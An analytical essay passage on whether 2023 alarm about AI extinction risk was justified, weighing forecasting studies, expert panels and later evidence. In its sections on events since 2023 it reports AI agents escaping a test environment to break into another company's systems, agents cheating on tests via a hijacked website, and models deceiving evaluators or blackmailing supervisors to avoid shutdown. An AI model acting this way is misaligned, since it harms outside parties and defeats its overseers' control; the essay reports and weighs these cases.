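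Critics of the surge often objected to different things. Weiss-Blatt's objection to outlandish headlines was about attention, Lewis's "nonsense with no basis in fact" was about credence, and Grady and Castro's plea for regulatory caution was about policy. Evidence for one complaint may not support another. Attention rose sharply in 2023 while the median AI researcher's credence did not change, so the headlines could have overshot even if the researchers' beliefs didn't.

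A year after the video, engineers drill into the dam, find its core sound and cut their estimate to 0.1 percent. In light of the later evidence, a resident who had said 2 percent all along was too worried, but her belief fit the evidence at the time. We should likewise use the evidence of 2023 to judge whether people's fear of AI was justified, and later evidence to judge whether it was accurate.

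### Whether there is a true level to compare with

Many researchers who study public alarm use the "social amplification of risk framework", which Roger Kasperson and colleagues set out in *The social amplification of risk* (1988) to explain why risks that technical experts consider minor often cause strong public concern. Kasperson and colleagues argued that psychological, social and institutional processes can amplify or weaken the public's response. In *The social amplification of risk framework* (2022), Kasperson, Webler and colleagues described the framework as an umbrella for other theories of risk, and an availability cascade would fit under it easily.

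Calling a risk "amplified" implies a baseline level of concern. According to *It was like the Titanic*, a blog post from the James Hutton Institute in Scotland, the sociologist Arie Rip asked in 1988 how anyone could tell that a risk had been amplified. A researcher who counts mentions of the Zika virus on Twitter still has to decide how many are too many, and the social amplification of risk framework offers no benchmark. The post adds that calling a risk amplified stigmatises the people who worry about it, while calling it neglected is a way to demand action. *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework* (Bearth and Siegrist, 2021) also questions the framework's normative approach to risk perception.

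The same problem affects attempts to measure attention to AI. Bryce (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, set media amplification in the context of 20 years of American news about risks. A similar comparison could show how unusual AI coverage in 2023 was, but unusual coverage isn't necessarily excessive.

The objection is especially awkward for extinction from AI, because the framework takes its baseline from technical experts and the technical experts disagree. In April and May 2023, while the surge was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about extinction from AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned group consisted of AI specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published the results in 2024. After eight weeks of reading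 and argument, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent, about 170 times lower. (An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that lasted at least a million years.)

Despite this much disagreement, some estimates can still be judged too high. The highest final estimate among the 22 participants was 55 percent, so a newspaper reader who gave extinction a 90 percent chance in 2023 had overshot whichever group was right. A reader who said 5 percent is much harder to judge, because that is above every sceptic's estimate, the highest of which was 2 percent, and well below the concerned group's median.

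The objection is also weaker against estimates of a risk's probability than against judgments of how much attention the risk deserves. The Hutton post describes its author and the author's partner, a statistician who is the more nervous flyer, and asks which of them is wrong. Perhaps neither is, since they may agree exactly on the chance of a crash and differ only in how much a small chance bothers them. People can also reasonably differ about how much attention a risk deserves. But if one person puts the probability at 20 percent and another at 0.12 percent, at least one of them has misjudged the evidence, or they have different evidence.

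Even without knowing the right level of concern, one can also study whether concern responds to evidence. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy still shows when its owner gains weight. If researchers' credence rose when AI systems did something alarming and fell when a feared ability failed to appear, that would be some sign that their concern followed the facts, although it would not reveal a constant error like the scale's.

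### Whether extinction probabilities mean anything

A more radical doubt is that nobody's probability of extinction from AI is good enough to serve as a standard. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The forecaster can use past cases, as car insurers do; use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a huge one; or rely on personal judgement and point to a good track record.

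Forecasts of extinction from AI can't draw on past cases or an established theory. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that forecasters' track records can't help either, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize exaggerating very small risks. They imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a number below 1 percent. If their questions covered events of every probability, from near impossible to near certain, it would take around a hundred million questions to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster came out ahead under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So a forecaster with an excellent record could say 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million.

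The number is so large because nearly all the questions in their example are ordinary ones on which the two forecasters agree. A test that used only rare events would need far fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events. If those forecasts are right, about three of the events should happen, and there is only a 5 percent chance that none will. If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose the habit. But forecasters who did well on floods and plane crashes might still be bad at judging AI, so the lack of similar past cases is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

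Narayanan and Kapoor also gave reasons to think that estimates run too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high estimate signals commitment to the cause. They also thought that an unsure forecaster would choose the higher end of their range, because scoring rules can severely penalize calling something nearly impossible if it then happens. This last reason is weak. A forecaster who thinks 1 percent and one in a million are equally likely to be right should give the average, about 0.5 percent, which is near the top of the range but not exaggerated. The point about who enters the field is better, because it could raise every estimate without anyone noticing.

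Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that forecasters might underestimate the risk too, but set this aside because people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify their numbers. That is a reasonable rule for deciding policy, but it doesn't show that anyone's credence in 2023 was too high. Aryeh Englander made a similar point in the comments on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil. If the forecasts are so unreliable, he asked, how could they be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk?

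The pair accepted that a unique event can have a probability in principle, but objected to how little evidence lay behind the AI risk estimates. Critics sometimes responded as if they had rejected such probabilities altogether. Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how probabilities should change with evidence.

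Molly Hickman, one of the researchers on the disagreement study, gave a better reply. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she argued that everyone who discusses the future makes forecasts, and that words such as "negligible" obscure them. She imagined someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1 percent. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of an attack multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of extinction after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Hickman seems not to have noticed, but the error supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said that the risk was negligible and that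 an attack would be worrying.

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would still describe AI risk with numbers, but with more than one. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one side has a star, and at most 4/6, because two sides don't. As a single probability, you might say 1/3, going by the sides you have seen. Lohn calls the 1/6 your "belief" in a star and the 4/6 its "plausibility", and the gap between them is due to your ignorance of the other three sides.

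On his account, an expert who gives extinction a 25 percent chance might have firm evidence on both sides, or might be 0.1 percent certain of catastrophe, 0.3 percent certain of safety and ignorant about the rest. In the second case, the evidence would allow any probability from 0.1 to 99.7 percent. Someone who thinks this was the state of knowledge in 2023 can't consistently say that a credence of 30 percent was too high, or that 1 percent was too low. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, if it succeeds, likewise undermines the estimates and the claim that people's credence overshot equally.

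Judging policy can be easier, because a measure may be worth taking at every probability in dispute. One of the sceptics in the disagreement study wrote that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. It would save about 960,000 of the world's eight billion people on average at the sceptics' 0.12 percent, and about 160 million at the concerned group's 20 percent. American regulators generally accept costs of around $10 million per life saved. If the policy cost $10 billion, it would be well within that limit even on the sceptics' estimate, at about $10,000 per life. If it cost $20 trillion, the price per life would be about $21 million on the sceptics' estimate, roughly twice the limit, but only $125,000 on the concerned group's.

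A government that adopted the cheaper policy would not have overshot under either group's estimate. The assumption that a policy would cut the risk by a tenth is weak, because nobody knows how much any policy would reduce it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates, so the two sides may disagree less about some policies than about the risk.

### Why waiting won't settle it

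Even if everyone agreed on what to compare, three obstacles make it hard to check the forecasts against events.

We can't judge extinction forecasts by waiting for the outcome. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to score them. If it survives to 2100, that won't settle whether a forecaster who said 20 percent was more accurate than one who said 0.12 percent, because both thought survival was more likely.

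Some researchers try to get around missing evidence with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. It has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. For AI extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the median from the 2022 tournament is now the obvious answer, so later forecasters may start from it and adjust only slightly. If they are right, reciprocal scoring would reward copying, and the resulting agreement would look like growing knowledge.

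**Alarm about a danger can prevent it.** Six of the 11 concerned participants in the disagreement study lowered their estimates between April and May 2023, and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to the political response to AI risk, so the surge itself made them less worried. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because of what they called a "shift in public consciousness". If the danger never arrives, people who were alarmed in 2023 can say that the alarm worked, as some did when the year 2000 began without major computer failures.

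In principle, a researcher could avoid this by asking what the risk would have been without the precautions. That question is clear for asteroids, which would keep coming whether or not anyone tried to deflect them. But one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI exists only because people build it, and that companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers don't want products that disobey them. So it's hard to say which efforts count as precautions and which would have happened regardless.

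Survival so far is weak evidence against the concerned group's view. If the group's 20 percent chance of extinction by 2100 were spread evenly over the years, the chance of extinction between mid-2023 and the end of 2026 would have been about 1 percent. Survival was therefore 99 percent probable if the concerned group was right and almost 100 percent probable if the sceptics were. That likelihood ratio of about 1.01 would move a reader who was undecided between the two groups in mid-2023 from 50 percent confidence in the concerned group's view to 49.7 percent.

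If the danger begins only when AI outperforms people at most tasks, and that happens in the 2030s, the quiet years before then are not evidence either way. Even if humanity is still alive in 2101, the likelihood ratio in favour of the sceptics would be only 1.25, which would lower a reader's credence in the danger from 50 to about 44 percent. Quiet years count heavily only against people who predicted early disaster. Someone who in 2023 gave extinction a 50 percent chance by the end of 2026 has lost considerable credibility, since survival was twice as probable on the sceptics' view as on theirs.

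Counting the deaths AI has already caused doesn't help much either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that any trend drawn from so few deaths would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction. But that trend would describe today's AI, and people are worried about systems that don't exist yet.

### Studies that could still help

Researchers can look for evidence of overshoot before 2100 by studying how people formed their beliefs and whether the events those people expect in the meantime occur. The table shows which results would point in each direction for four kinds of study.

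| Evidence | Overshoot | Undershoot | Tracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dated records of what changed signatories' minds | Credence jumped after famous people spoke, with no new evidence | Alarming evidence left credence unchanged | Credence changed when the evidence did |
| Private answers before people see others' | Seeing others' answers raises credence by more than those answers justify | People publicly give lower numbers than they hold privately | Others' answers move people about as much as they should |
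| Forecasts conditional on events | Warning signs that people expected don't appear | Warning signs that people thought unlikely appear | Warning signs appear about as often as people forecast |
| Tournament questions that resolve in 2030 | The least worried forecasters prove the most accurate about AI | The most worried forecasters prove the most accurate | Forecasters near the middle prove the most accurate |

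A researcher would collect dated emails, drafts, lecture slides and posts from before and after each person signed, then mark what each person cited as the reason for any change. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Similar coding could separate reasons like "GPT-4 can reason better than I expected" from reasons like "Hinton is worried". Documents from the time are better than interviews, because people misremember why they changed their minds and prefer reasons that flatter them. The researcher would also need records from people who declined to sign, since the signatories are only the people whose concern was high enough to sign.

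The disagreement study is a small record of this kind, because its participants explained their changes within weeks of making them. Average estimates fell in both groups, from 28.4 to 23.8 percent among the concerned and from 0.54 to 0.46 percent among the sceptics, although Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement came in the same two months. The 22 participants didn't share the general rise in concern, but the organisers had chosen them because they disagreed strongly, so they were probably harder to sway than most.

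An experimenter could ask people for a credence before showing them anyone else's, then show half of them the names on the extinction statement and ask everyone again. A rise among those who saw the names could be reasonable, because other people's opinions are evidence, so the size of the rise matters. Suppose the names took the typical person from 3 to 15 percent. That would be reasonable only if the names had a likelihood ratio of about 5.7. In the example of the hikers, a herd provides that much evidence only when each hiker's test strip is about 80 percent accurate. Someone who thinks the signers' private evidence was closer to a strip that is 60 percent accurate should conclude that the names had too much influence.

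It is too late to collect properly independent estimates for 2023, since almost everyone who works on AI has now seen the statement and the survey medians. Researchers could still collect them for later developments. For example, outside experts could test a new system separately before its release and write down their estimates before seeing one another's reactions. Asking the same people for public and anonymous answers would also show whether anyone was hiding concern or pretending to have it.

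**Conditional forecasts.** In the disagreement study, participants suggested events that might happen by 2030 and estimated how probable each was and how much it would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question a "crux" if its answer would greatly change someone's estimate. In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, and the chance that AI systems will show by 2030 that they can copy themselves and avoid shutdown at 35 percent. If they do, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28 percent, and if they don't, she will lower it to about 16. Others can check whether she does. If AI systems haven't shown this by 2030 and she stays at 20 percent, she is basing her estimate on something other than evidence.

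One of the best questions in the study was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 percent chance and the median sceptic 1 percent. A "yes" would be 25 times as probable on the concerned group's view, while a "no" would be about 1.3 times as probable on the sceptics' view. A "no" would still be slightly stronger evidence for the sceptics than a century without extinction.

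But the answer to that question would narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates of the chance of catastrophe by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. That is a large increase, but the estimate would still be far below 20 percent. The groups disagreed mainly about later steps, such as how fast society would react and whether even a very capable AI could kill everyone. Their estimates were closer over the next thousand years. The median concerned participant gave a 40 percent chance of terrible outcomes from AI in that time, including extinction and lasting misery, and the median sceptic gave 30 percent.

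It can also be unclear whether an event should raise or lower estimates of risk. Participants answered two versions of a question about the chance of existential catastrophe if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median was 37 percent on the version they spent about ten minutes on and 17 percent on the version they spent about an hour on. The 17 percent figure was lower than their estimate if the events didn't happen. Deaths would show that AI was dangerous but might also frighten governments into controlling it. Anyone who plans to use such events as evidence should ask forecasters beforehand which effect they expect to be stronger.

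For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people who already agreed with them would change their minds. For the concerned group, these people were five named researchers who work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. If three of them halved their estimates, the group's median would fall to 6 percent; otherwise it would be about 32 percent. The sceptics would move to 1 percent if the median superforecaster reached 5 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly expected their peers' new opinions to reflect new information, but admit they couldn't rule out deference. If each person in a group defers to the others, one mistaken change of mind could spread through all of them. Expert opinion in 2030 will therefore be a poor standard for judging the surge unless the experts can also say what changed their minds.

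The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked its panel of experts for forecasts that depend on how fast AI improves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 was slow, and at 10 percent if it was rapid. By 2030, people will know roughly how fast AI has improved, and they will have a forecast that experts made in advance for that pace. But the experts had already lived through the 2023 surge, so their forecasts may contain whatever error it caused.

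The 2022 tournament is a better source here because its participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions have resolved so far, and participants who did well on them were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly. More questions will resolve in 2030, including the date of the first publicly known advanced AI and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. The institute can then check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on extinction.

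One 2030 question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about superintelligence, will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the likelihood ratio will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09. The answer also depends on one man's judgement of a vague term, the kind of ambiguity that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about in forecasts of AI milestones.

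A "yes" would support the tournament's more worried group on how soon powerful AI would arrive, which is the first probability in Bengio's formula. It would leave open whether people could control such a system, and it would not affect Richards and colleagues' argument about machines' dependence on human labour. To test those steps, forecasters would need questions about robots running mines and power stations without people, or about AI systems successfully resisting correction.

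## What has happened since 2023

The next round of tournament questions resolves in 2030, but since the 2023 surge some forecasts have already resolved, governments have tested AI systems for dangerous abilities, and companies have caught their own systems breaking into other organisations' computers. Much of this evidence shows that AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. Far less of it bears on whether people could lose control of AI, or whether everyone would die if they did.

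### Forecasts of AI progress

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated how well AI would do on several standard tests, including MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They also estimated when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities that each group of participants gave to the actual results.

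| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio in favour of the experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. Someone undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress should now lean towards the experts, with odds of 3 or 4 to 1 being reasonable. Multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1, but that overcounts the evidence, because the four results mostly reflect the fact that language models improved faster than expected.

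The experts may also have done better on AI with little foresight, perhaps because specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own fields and AI happened to change rapidly. In climate technology, experts also expected more change than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

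Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was not correlated with their views on extinction. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but that doesn't mean their median estimate of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100 was much too low. Suppose one of them had given a 75 percent chance that AI would outperform people at most tasks by 2100, and a 0.5 percent chance that everyone would die if it did. Her estimate of extinction risk would be about 0.38 percent. If the events since 2022 made her certain that such AI was coming, her estimate would rise only to 0.5 percent. Nearly all of her disagreement with a worried expert would be about what happens after such AI arrives, which an AI's Olympiad medal doesn't test.

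She might also decide that AI is more dangerous if it arrives early, because governments and engineers will have less time to prepare. That is sensible, but it is a judgement about how well societies cope under pressure, which test scores don't measure.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman drew a similar line after far more impressive results. In September 2026 OpenAI said its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds more manuscripts. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepted that many of the claimed results are correct but denied that they show AI can keep improving itself without people, the process that many extinction scenarios start from. Existing systems can improve parts of their own machinery, but people set the objectives. He compared this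 to biology, where researchers have made many components of a living cell but have never got them to sustain one another.

His comparison shows only that the last step may be hard. He also asks how a machine trained to meet set objectives could come up with something like general relativity, but a system wouldn't need a new theory of physics to outwit the people supervising it. And if engineers keep supplying whatever the machines lack, AI could become very powerful without improving itself unaided.

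The people who became alarmed in 2023 were closer to the evidence on the speed of AI progress than the calmer forecasters of 2022, who underestimated it. The forecasting questions that have been scored do not favour any view on the risk of extinction.

### Hacking and biology

The 2023 surge helped to create what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the main sources of evidence about dangerous AI abilities. That year the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. He announced the institute at the Bletchley summit in November, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's tests could have produced reassuring results, although a critic could suspect it of wanting to find danger because it employs people to look for it.

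The institute measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own. It first found that this length was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. With a doubling time of five months instead of eight, the length grows by a factor of about 5.3 a year instead of 2.8.

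Evidence from real attacks is less dramatic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) explains that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

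Even the rise in reported attacks is hard to interpret. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. AI had been in the headlines since September, and an organisation that has just read about AI hackers is more likely to suspect one. Attacks may well have multiplied, but the number of reports also depends on how much attention AI is getting.

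By early December, America's National Security Agency had urged immediate upgrades to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that he would wait for a clearer picture before covering the warning in full. If AI has weakened widely used codes, that is a new ability, not just an easier way to do something already possible.

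For biology the evidence is more mixed. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. Safeguards against misuse had improved, but those on every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. A randomized trial reported in February 2026 measured the effect on people more directly. Novices were asked to carry out biology procedures in a laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. The AI group was no more likely to complete the whole series of tasks, though it did somewhat better on some individual ones. A model that can answer many questions about laboratory work may therefore not make a beginner good at it. These results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

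AI's abilities in hacking and biology add to extinction risk mainly through deliberate misuse. The abilities that matter for loss of control are those a system would need to escape supervision. According to the House of Lords Library, experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, though some systems had begun to show rudimentary forms of the abilities needed. The experts disagreed about when, if ever, AI would become able to do so.

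People who warned in 2023 that AI would soon be useful to hackers were right, and readers who dismissed them as alarmists underestimated the risk. The warnings about biology remain unproven. But AI's ability to break into more systems adds little to the case that it could cause human extinction unless it can also stop people from switching it off.

### Agents that broke the rules

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 700 agents took part in the attack and were trying to solve a problem. Reuters also found that OpenAI's agents had earlier taken over a volunteer-edited German website and used it to cheat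 in tests. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions both episodes.

Researchers had already seen models deceive their evaluators or try to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down, but TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) notes that those situations were staged. The people who wrote them chose which temptations to include. Nobody staged the July break-in, and its victim was a real company.

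Although the agents in these incidents weren't alive, they pursued an objective by means that their owners hadn't authorised and would have forbidden. This counts against an argument that Andreessen, one of the critics, made in 2023. He thought it a category error to expect AI to act against people, because it isn't alive and has no goals of its own. Tegmark feared exactly this combination of competence and the wrong aim.

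A sceptic could reasonably reply that the agents were doing badly what people had told them to do, inside a test that people had failed to seal, so the episode was a security failure of the kind that companies learn from. OpenAI afterwards promised closer monitoring and temporarily paused training of a powerful model. The agents also depended on data centres that people build and power, so Richards and colleagues' argument about physical dependence still stands. In the 2023 disagreement study, the test was whether AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Breaking into another company's computers is a step towards those abilities but doesn't demonstrate all three.

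The number of incidents alone also isn't enough to judge how worried to be. The Los Angeles Times describes a sharp rise in 2026, but companies also ran many more agents that year. Ten incidents would be far more alarming among ten thousand agents than among ten billion. A rise in incidents could reflect worse behaviour, wider use or closer monitoring, and it is hard to tell which without knowing the number of agents.

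Under Bengio's formula, an incident could lower a reader's estimate of the risk. The made-up values used earlier gave a risk of 12 percent. Suppose the events of 2026 persuade a reader to raise the chance of superhuman AI within ten years from 40 to 60 percent, and the chance that someone makes such an AI dangerously autonomous from 20 to 50 percent. Her estimate rises to 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 23 percent. If she also thinks the scare will make governments and companies more careful, raising the chance that defences work from 50 to 80 percent, her estimate falls to 9 percent, below the original 12.

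She would need a reason for the 80 percent, of course. A single pause in training is thin support for it.

The incidents therefore suggest that ordinary concern in 2023 about AI escaping its owners' control was in line with the evidence, and that people who flatly dismissed the risk underestimated it. They don't show whether 5 percent or half a percent was the better estimate of the probability of extinction.

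### Predictions that have come due

Few of the 2023 warnings had a deadline, and those that did are easy to misremember. In June 2023 Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak on AI, gave a television interview that newspapers reported as a warning that AI could kill many people within two years. He had said that the models he expected to exist in two years could pose threats, such as biological or cyber weapons, that might kill many people, though not everyone. In July, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that if current trends continued for two or three years, there was a substantial risk that AI would be able to supply the knowledge that would-be biological attackers lack.

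The two-year period in Clifford's warning ended in June 2025, and the three-year period in Amodei's ended in July 2026. No AI-enabled attack is known to have killed people on close to the scale they described. Readers of the 2023 headlines who expected mass deaths by now were wrong, and the coverage was exaggerated on this point.

The two men's own statements hold up better because they were about what AI would make possible, not what people would do with it. AI could make an attack possible for years before anyone carried one out, so the laboratory trial is better evidence than the lack of attacks. It used models from almost exactly two years after Amodei spoke, and they didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers, which counts against the early end of his range. But the trial didn't cover skilled people or models from the third year after he spoke.

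Amodei also claimed only a risk. Suppose that by "substantial" he meant 30 percent, and that a sceptic would have said 3 percent. If AI has in fact not acquired the ability, the sceptic had given that outcome a 97 percent chance and Amodei 70 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 in the sceptic's favour. Even this calculation is a guess, because Amodei never gave a number.

Smaller harms have grown. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. But criminals were defrauding people online long before chatbots, and the totals don't show how much of the increase is due to AI. On 27 November 2026 an attack disrupted some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham inferred from its speed and character that AI tools were responsible, but investigators had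 not yet confirmed this. Benefit payments continued, and there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

None of this harm resembles extinction, and by itself it is poor evidence for or against extinction risk. The same harm could have occurred by 2026 whether people were about to lose control of AI or AI was only going to make crime easier.

### Two panels of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of May and June 2026 included AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its question about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years covered 2030, 2050 and 2100. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

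| Median expert's chance of the catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts clearly think that speed matters. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. They disagreed about how large a disaster would become, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

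Even so, the median expert sees a 90 percent chance of no such catastrophe, although AI by then would have matched the best people at everything. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would also leave more than seven billion people alive, so the panel's chance of extinction can't be higher than these figures and may be much lower. The figures roughly match the 5 to 10 percent that AI researchers have given in surveys, but those survey questions were about a worse outcome and named no date.

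The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median forecast was 70 percent among superforecasters, 62 percent among experts and 35 percent among the public. If expert opinion is the standard, ordinary people were underestimating this risk three years after the surge, which doesn't fit the usual picture of public panic. They could still have exaggerated the chance of extinction, since vivid stories about the end of the world may not make people think about faulty control systems in power stations.

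A study under way a few months earlier sounds far more alarming. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk between 2025 and 2030. If organisations carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. They gave the highest probability, 21.5 percent, to AI with dangerous capabilities. If organisations took practical, affordable precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

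Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A computer failure could qualify through financial losses alone, so those numbers don't mean that the experts expected the end of civilisation. The 18 risks also can't be combined as if they were independent, because one large cyberattack could count under several headings. Doing so would give at least an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, a conclusion that Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing.

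The two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile even for financial losses. The institute's experts gave at most a one in four chance that AI of any kind would cause a $100 billion loss or 50 deaths by 2031. Saeri's experts gave nearly as high a chance to a single category of risk, with a higher threshold for deaths. This may be partly because Saeri and colleagues reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reported medians. Saeri's panel also consisted of AI risk specialists, many of whom had volunteered, and each rated only the risks they knew about. They may be better informed or more frightened than other experts, and some are probably both.

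The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity removes most of the pressure to agree with famous colleagues. But the answers in the second and third rounds are not independent, because each expert has seen what the others think. The experts could count one another's answers as fresh evidence, as the hikers who wrote down probabilities could. Reading the reasons should help, as it helped Chad when he checked Beth's working.

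The two panels show that informed people in 2025 and 2026 took large AI disasters seriously, and that most of the disasters they had in mind would not cause human extinction. Neither panel can show that the 2023 surge was right, because everyone on both had lived through it.

### The second surge

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote online that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the aims people intend, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, said senior staff were generally the most worried, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Klainerman reports that Coxon's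 thread drew more than 170 million views within days. A week later *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging.

This looks like 2023 again, including the timing. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on the day Coxon resigned, so a chart of headlines can't show which people were reacting to the technology and which to him.

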